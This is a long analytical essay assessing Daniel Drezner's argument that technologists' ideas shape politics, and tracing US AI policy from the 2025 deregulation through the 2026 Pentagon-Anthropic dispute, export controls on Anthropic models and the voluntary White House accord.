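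The second column assumes that the survivors recover completely. If the disaster also reduced the future population by just 1.5 percent, its expected loss would rise to 10.5 billion and climate change would be the worse risk again. Nobody has good evidence about how well civilisation would recover from losing three quarters of its people, so a longtermist can't be confident in the ranking either. This is a better objection than Drezner's because it casts doubt on the conclusion while accepting that future people matter.

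Drezner's objection also depends on the risk from AI being small, and many people who worry about AI don't think it is. He cites *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI and about one in a thousand from climate change. If AI had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, the expected death toll among people alive today would be 800 million. On that count alone, AI would outrank the hypothetical climate disaster unless the disaster's probability were above about 13 percent.

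Ord's estimate may be far too high, as there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against. But a dispute over the estimate is about how dangerous AI is, which Drezner doesn't discuss. The funders also pay academics at Oxford and Cambridge to study the question, which doesn't obviously suggest that they trust only themselves.

### "A form of murder"

Drezner groups longtermism with effective accelerationism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. He describes all three as variants of a "rationalist approach to policy problems" whose followers don't examine how they calculate and perceive risk. His example is Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down costs lives and is "a form of murder". Drezner calls this a severe calculation that discounts various systemic risks, which arise in closely connected systems, such as finance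 or power grids, where one failure can set off others.

His answer is right, and a simple calculation strengthens it. Suppose AI would prevent a million deaths a year, so a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000, it would on average save more of the 8 billion people now alive than would die because of it. Andreessen counts the deaths from delay but leaves out the reduced risk of extinction. He also stretches the word "murder", which normally means killing somebody on purpose. Nobody would charge a regulator with murder for holding back a drug for testing, even though people may die during the delay.

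The people who fund work on AI risk also reason this way, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Andreessen. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Musk signed the letter. That October, Andreessen listed "existential risk" among his enemies. Both camps tend to settle present questions with guesses about enormous future stakes, and Drezner could fairly have criticised both for it. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that the rationalists "trusted their own internal judgment", which fits either camp. But anyone who treats them as one group can't predict whether a given technologist will want AI regulated or left alone, which is what a political scientist would most want to know.

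### From start-ups to politics

Drezner's other main argument is that technologists' politics come partly from wanting others to take them seriously as thinkers. He points to their conferences, their manifestos and Thiel's private lectures. He thinks political economists miss this motive because they usually assume that people favour the policies that make them richer. He argues that ideas can change what people want, as well as give them excuses for what they already wanted.

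Economists call it the "winner's curse" when the bidder who most overestimated a prize wins the auction for it. Drezner doesn't explain his title, but he presumably means that people who have won in business overestimate their own ideas. He says much of Silicon Valley's intellectual culture consists of lessons from start-ups, which technologists apply to politics and philosophy.

On this point Drezner quotes *Silicon Valley’s Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions* (Farrell, 2025), which opens with the extreme case of Ross Ulbricht. Ulbricht ran Silk Road, an online drug market, and assigned its users readings by the anarchist libertarian Murray Rothbard. A market operator could rob or spy on its customers much as a bad government might, but Ulbricht believed that competition would prevent this. He turned the fact that customers can shop elsewhere into a theory of how people could live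 without a state. Farrell finds a milder version of this thinking in the books that founders recommend to each other. Much of this reading is advice on building a start-up, and he thinks such advice can be political.

Drezner's own example is Curtis Yarvin, a former programmer who wants to turn the United States into an autocracy run like a Silicon Valley start-up. Drezner dismisses Yarvin's writing as "historically illiterate" without arguing against it. The analogy is flawed because most start-ups fail. Investors can tolerate this because they own shares in many, and unhappy employees can resign, but citizens have one country and usually can't leave it so easily.

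Utrata, writing in the same forum, suggests why founders might like the idea anyway. Modern companies are already authoritarian, since only shareholders have votes, and she thinks charter cities appeal to technologists because they would bring the same kind of rule into government. Drezner says "many" technologists have embraced Yarvin, but he doesn't say how many or who.

### The group chats

Drezner thinks these ideas survive because rich people seldom hear criticism. He quotes the writer David Frum, who said that a dangerous pleasure of great wealth is never having to be told that "you are completely wrong". His evidence about technologists comes from *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025). Smith, the editor of the news site Semafor, spoke to about 20 members of private chats on Signal and WhatsApp, many of which revolved around Andreessen. He concluded that Silicon Valley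 and the new right had formed their alliance in these chats. One of the main organisers, Sriram Krishnan, later became the White House's senior policy adviser for AI.

In 2020 several liberal writers who had signed an open letter in Harper's magazine joined a group chat with Andreessen and the conservative activist Christopher Rufo. A year later two of them, Kmele Foster and Thomas Chatterton Williams, co-wrote a New York Times article against laws that banned the teaching of critical race theory. Andreessen reacted furiously to Williams, according to one member, and the group broke up. Its breakup over a single article about free speech is good evidence for Drezner's argument.

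Drezner's quotations from Smith are less reliable. He uses a member's remark that the chats were "coordinating our reality" to describe technologists, but the speaker, Williams, was talking about political and media elites in general. His sentence began, "It's the same thing happening on both sides". The phrase "vehicle for groupthink" comes from the academic Richard Hanania and refers to a different chat, which Andreessen had asked him to fill with "smart right-wing people". Members chosen that way were likely to agree with each other, but Hanania says they didn't want to hear that Trump's denial of his election defeat was false.

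Drezner also leaves out a later group chat that partly contradicts him, because some technologists used it to talk with their political opponents. The chat, Chatham House, began in 2024 and grew to about 300 members, including the Democratic billionaire Mark Cuban, the economist Larry Summers and the Democratic analyst David Shor. Cuban regularly argued with conservatives there. By April 2025 Sacks had lost patience with Trump's critics in the group, called it worthless and asked for a new one "with just smart people". The broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Tyler Winklevoss and a venture capitalist then left.

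Another member told Smith that in the chats "the writers were bending toward the billionaires". Drezner doesn't use this remark, though it supports his 2017 argument about money better than the ones he chose, because critics who soften their views around a rich man leave him thinking he has won the argument.

Rufo told Smith that he had joined the chats to radicalise technologists, whom he saw as promising new partners for the right. The technologists were open to an outsider who wanted to convert them, as Drezner says thought leaders do, but much less open to outsiders who disagreed with them.

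### Ideas or interests

Drezner claims only that material interest can't explain everything technologists do, which few people would deny. It is harder to tell how much ideas explain, because ideas and interests usually favor the same actions. The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* gives the example of Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir and wrote a doctoral thesis on the philosopher Theodor Adorno and the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Karp said on television that the world had improved since the 1940s because of America's superior ability to "organize violence". He may well believe it, but his company also sells software to the military. Similarly, Musk would need rockets whether he wanted to settle Mars or win launch contracts.

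The best test of whether ideas matter apart from interests is to look for cases where an idea costs its holder money. The founders who told Ferenstein and his colleagues that they favoured higher taxes on the rich passed this test, at least in what they said. Tallinn and Moskovitz have given large sums to research on AI risk, which looks like another case, but both also invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Andreessen's accelerationism fails the test because his firm profits when AI companies grow quickly. He may still be sincere, but Drezner can't use his manifesto to show that ideas matter apart from interests.

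In *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, Farrell argues that business models shaped the Valley's political thinking. He calls this account "more reductive" than that of Tanner Greer, a conservative writer who emphasises the books the Valley's leaders read. If Farrell is right, founders sincerely believe what they have learned from running their businesses, and there is little point in asking whether the belief or the business came first.

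Julie Cohen (2025), a legal scholar, distinguishes two aims. She argues that oligarchs ordinarily try to influence regulators to protect the ways they make money, but that under Trump's second administration they are trying to rebuild financial and public institutions to gain more direct control over them. Such control might serve a vision of the future or simply protect a fortune, so her distinction doesn't settle the question in Drezner's favor. It does suggest looking for evidence in efforts to rebuild institutions, because a technologist who only wanted lower costs would have less reason to attempt them.

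No scholar seems to have published a reply to Drezner's essay, although the British International Studies Association scheduled two roundtables for June 2026 under the same title as Atal and colleagues' forum. The strongest challenge comes from Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler in that forum, who think the state is recruiting technology companies for its own purposes. For decades, scholars on the left had described a transnational capitalist class whose interests no longer depended on any one country. Taggart and Schindler argue that rivalry between the United States and China has broken up this class, because each government now wants control of chips, AI and data networks.

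Companies have responded in different ways. Apple tried to stay on good terms with both countries and moved some production to India and Vietnam, but Trump attacked it for not moving production to the United States. Intel, which was struggling, embraced the Biden administration's subsidies for making chips at home. OpenAI, SpaceX and Palantir have sought partnerships with the Pentagon, and the authors suggest that larger defence budgets might help AI companies, which have had trouble making a profit. They conclude that the technology oligarchs are "anything but independent from the US state".

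This challenges Drezner's prediction that technologists' "dubious intellectual whims" will keep producing policy. If Taggart and Schindler are right, Washington will adopt the whims that help it compete with China and ignore the rest, so rockets and faster AI would get more support than private cities. Drezner could still be right about technologists' beliefs, since a founder can think centuries ahead while needing a government contract this year.

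Their evidence is stronger for companies like Apple and Intel, which needed something from the government, than for men who helped put that government in office. The description they quote from the writer Jamie Merchant, "an aspiring oligarchy overthrowing an old one by seizing government power", is closer to Atal's view than to their own.

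## US AI policy from deregulation to government testing, 2025 to 2026

Drezner predicted in December 2025 that technologists' intellectual whims would keep turning into policy. AI is a good test of this prediction because technologists care about it more than most subjects and Trump had put one of them in charge of it. David Sacks, the investor who had posted the list of Trump's supporters, became the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He worked part-time and kept his job at his venture capital firm. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest.

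### Deregulation and the race with China

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The order did not require anyone to get permission to release a model. Three days after revoking it, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, the same month that Andreessen and Horowitz cited AI policy as one of their reasons for backing Trump.

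The administration itself justified deregulation by pointing to competition with China. On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best. Officials argued that the United States' lead was too small to allow rules that slowed its companies down. Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI made the same argument in March when it asked the government to override state laws with federal law, which is known as pre-emption.

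A small US lead over China makes delay riskier. But DeepSeek caught up even though Chinese companies must put chatbots through a government security assessment before offering them to the public. The small lead is therefore an argument against rules that cause long delays, and it has little bearing on a duty to report test results.

House Republicans then put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the tax and spending bill that Musk was trying to defeat. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for the ban, according to the Financial Times. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposed it, as did many Republican governors and state attorneys general. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

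Sacks had more success inside the White House. He co-wrote the AI Action Plan, which the administration published on 23 July with more than 90 proposals. They included faster permits for data centres, support for models that anyone can download, and exports of American AI systems to allies. The plan also recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Its proposal for government scientists to test leading models for national security risks drew less notice at the time. On the same day the plan was published, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models free of what he called "woke" ideology.

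### State laws and chips in December 2025

That autumn Republicans again tried and failed to get a ban on state AI laws through Congress, this time in the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an order against the state laws. A president can't cancel state laws himself, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered worst and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. He also asked Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal law that would override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

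Sacks was the order's main champion. The industry also funded the cause through Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favoured light national rules. Its chief backers were Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Brockman separately gave $25 million to Trump's own super PAC, as Jordan Schneider recalled in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic v DoW*.

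Three days before the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to "approved customers" in China. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. He had already let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, for a 15 percent share, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person for access to the Chinese market, and Sacks supported him.

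Supporters of the argument from competition with China disagree about chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that since 2022 the United States had tried to keep "as large of a lead as possible" by denying China advanced chips, and he thinks the H200 decision effectively ended that policy. ITIF, a think tank that favours the sales, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that they take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for Nvidia's research into its next chips, and keep Chinese AI companies dependent on American technology. On this reasoning the 25 percent fee is a mistake, because it gives back part of the advantage.

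US officials saw signs that Beijing might limit its companies' H200 purchases as support for selling the chips to China. They reasoned that if China's leaders feared imports would weaken Chinese chipmakers, the sales must be good for America, according to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*. But a government that can limit imports can also choose which to allow. Beijing reportedly later let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy H200s, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. That gave three of China's strongest AI developers better chips while leaving Beijing free to reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

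Selling chips to China also reduces the supply for American customers if Nvidia has limited manufacturing capacity. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts expect chips for China to displace equal or better ones for the US market. It also reports that the Commerce Department now approves the sales case by case.

### What Drezner has said about AI

Drezner wrote about the economics of this race in late 2025 in *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post recommending work by three other people. The first reading is a Financial Times column by Gillian Tett on whether AI investment had become a bubble. Ten loss-making AI start-ups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were together worth close to $1 trillion, and chipmakers and AI companies were financing each other in ways that reminded Tett of banks and insurers before 2008. Drezner worried about how much of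 the investment relied on debt. In his view, every bubble starts with a real rise in the value of something and becomes dangerous when investors overreact, so he didn't conclude that AI was worthless.

His second reading is about *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding studies general purpose technologies, such as electricity, which eventually change almost every industry. He argues that a country gains more from spreading such a technology through the rest of its economy than from leading the industry that makes it. If he is right, America could have the best AI models and still fall behind a country whose factories, hospitals and offices made better use of AI.

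Drezner had replied to Ding in a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*. He accepts that such a technology takes a long time to affect productivity after its invention, and mentions the economist Zvi Griliches's argument that an industry can take a generation to make the best use of one. But he objects that the theory is hard to act on. If the lag is that long, one country begins to overtake another decades before anyone can see it, and politicians have no reason to plan so far ahead. Even the best grand strategy would then fail if a rival spread the technology faster.

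This is a good reason to doubt that governments will follow Ding's advice, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. It may also be too pessimistic, because Ding recommends training large numbers of ordinary engineers, and a government that did so could expect some benefit within a few years. The objection is also hard to reconcile with his later claim that states can plan ahead because they last, unless we distinguish the state from the politicians who run it for a few years.

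The third reading is Farrell's "AI as Governance", which treats AI as a new way of coordinating people, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. Farrell urges political scientists to study how AI might change markets and bureaucracies, even if the effects take decades to appear. Drezner agreed and added that American leaders were already using "crude AI tools" to help make decisions.

In August 2026 Drezner returned to AI in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*. As an academic dean, he considers AI extremely useful for research but worries that professors will stop assigning papers to prevent students from cheating with it. Most of the post is about two opinion articles that criticised the administration. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, had used AI to shorten his article for the Financial Times, which broke an explicit rule of the paper, and critics attacked him for it. The billionaire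 investor Stanley Druckenmiller's article in The Wall Street Journal got a very different reaction. Drezner says the contrast shows how unequal the marketplace of ideas is. It is a good example of his argument about wealth, although Hausmann's breach of the rule is another difference between the two cases.

The following month, in *Welcome to the Wile E. Coyote Moment*, Drezner said Trump's "tone-deaf remarks about AI" were helping to spook the markets. He doesn't seem to have published a post in 2026 on Anthropic, chip exports or AI regulation.

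### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By then the administration had begun to give AI companies orders. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human control, and it refused to drop those terms. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* reports that Hegseth then threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats his company's model as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Biden had also used the Defense Production Act, for the reporting rule that Trump repealed.

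At the end of February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk, as Rosen (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. No American company had received that label before. According to R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, the government normally uses the statute behind the designation against suppliers from hostile countries. The statute is meant for products that an enemy might sabotage, not for a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy calls the designation "legally dubious" and criticises other industry leaders for staying silent.

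Later in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's ban, which she considered probable retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The courts have not made a final decision, and Anthropic has not regained the Pentagon as a customer. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, ruled out the company's return.

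The Pentagon had a reasonable point that elected governments should control their armed forces and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto military operations. But if it disliked Anthropic's terms, it could switch to another supplier, and it did so within hours, when OpenAI announced its own agreement. The designation went beyond switching suppliers and punished Anthropic for refusing.

Sacks had mocked Anthropic for making "woke AI", but he soon left his post. Like Musk, he was a special government employee, and in late March he said he had used up the 130 days he was allowed in that role. He stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, which also included Andreessen, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. They could still advise Trump, but none of them ran AI policy day to day.

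### Government access before release

In April Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos because it was so good at finding security holes in software. The administration, which had spent a year removing rules, now wanted to see such models early. In June Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. He said he did not intend to require licenses for them.

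Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Two days later, according to Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. One of the article's sources said Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to a request from the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spent the next day trying to persuade Amodei to withdraw the model. An official later said that Anthropic's response had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

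On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because American law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, considered the action unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

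The government had partly lifted its export ban on Anthropic's new models by 27 June, but it still controlled which companies could use them. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had also agreed to let the administration screen users of its latest model. Addington (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* that Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, after Anthropic had promised more safeguards.

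The quarrel with Anthropic can't explain OpenAI's concession, because OpenAI had signed the Pentagon's contract and its president had given Trump's super PAC $25 million. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove and where they could appeal. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework.

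### The September accord

Trump was still saying in September that AI needed no regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called him a fool for it, but also warned against leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. Economists call this regulatory capture, when companies shape rules to suit themselves. Writers on the right had a similar suspicion, which Reason had expressed in June in the headline *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026).

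On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI and that federal agencies must now use it. In *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence*, Clark (2026) presented the signing to conservative readers as a step forward for American leadership in AI.

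Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines on 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

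The accord is voluntary, but the companies know what the government did in June. Three weeks after the signing, Michael argued that export controls could keep AI labs in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The threat of export controls may make the commitments more effective than most corporate promises, but it also leaves enforcement to officials who have already used their powers against a company that disagreed with them.

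### Testing Drezner's prediction

Most of the policies that fit Drezner's prediction came before he made it. The clearest example is the July 2025 order against "woke" models. Musk, Andreessen and Sacks had complained about the politics of chatbots for years, and the order gave AI companies another condition to meet with no obvious way to profit from it. The repeal of Biden's order also fits, though less well. It matched Andreessen's belief that nobody should slow technology down, but it also reduced paperwork for companies he had invested in.

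Lobbying explains the decisions of December 2025 better than ideas do. Companies that sell one product nationwide would rather not follow fifty sets of state rules, regardless of their views on humanity's future. Nvidia wanted Chinese customers, and Trump wanted a share of the revenue. Ideas may have helped Sacks justify both decisions, but the companies would have asked for them anyway.

In 2026 the federal government overruled the industry. The officials who confronted Anthropic in June were a former hedge fund manager and a cyber security adviser, and they were reacting to a specific weakness in one product. The Pentagon dispute is harder to classify because Michael, who was on the government's side, came from Silicon Valley, where he had been a senior executive at Uber. Still, a defence official with no interest in technology could have made the same demand.

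Drezner might answer that testing models before release was also an idea from technologists. Anthropic asked the government in March 2025 to improve its ability to test models for national security risks, and funders of research on existential risk had wanted such tests for longer. But if his prediction covers their ideas as well as Andreessen's, both the repeal of Biden's reporting rule and the return of government testing would confirm it, and almost no AI policy could count against it. The prediction is testable only if it refers to the accelerationist ideas of the men closest to Trump, and on AI those ideas lost influence within six months of his essay.
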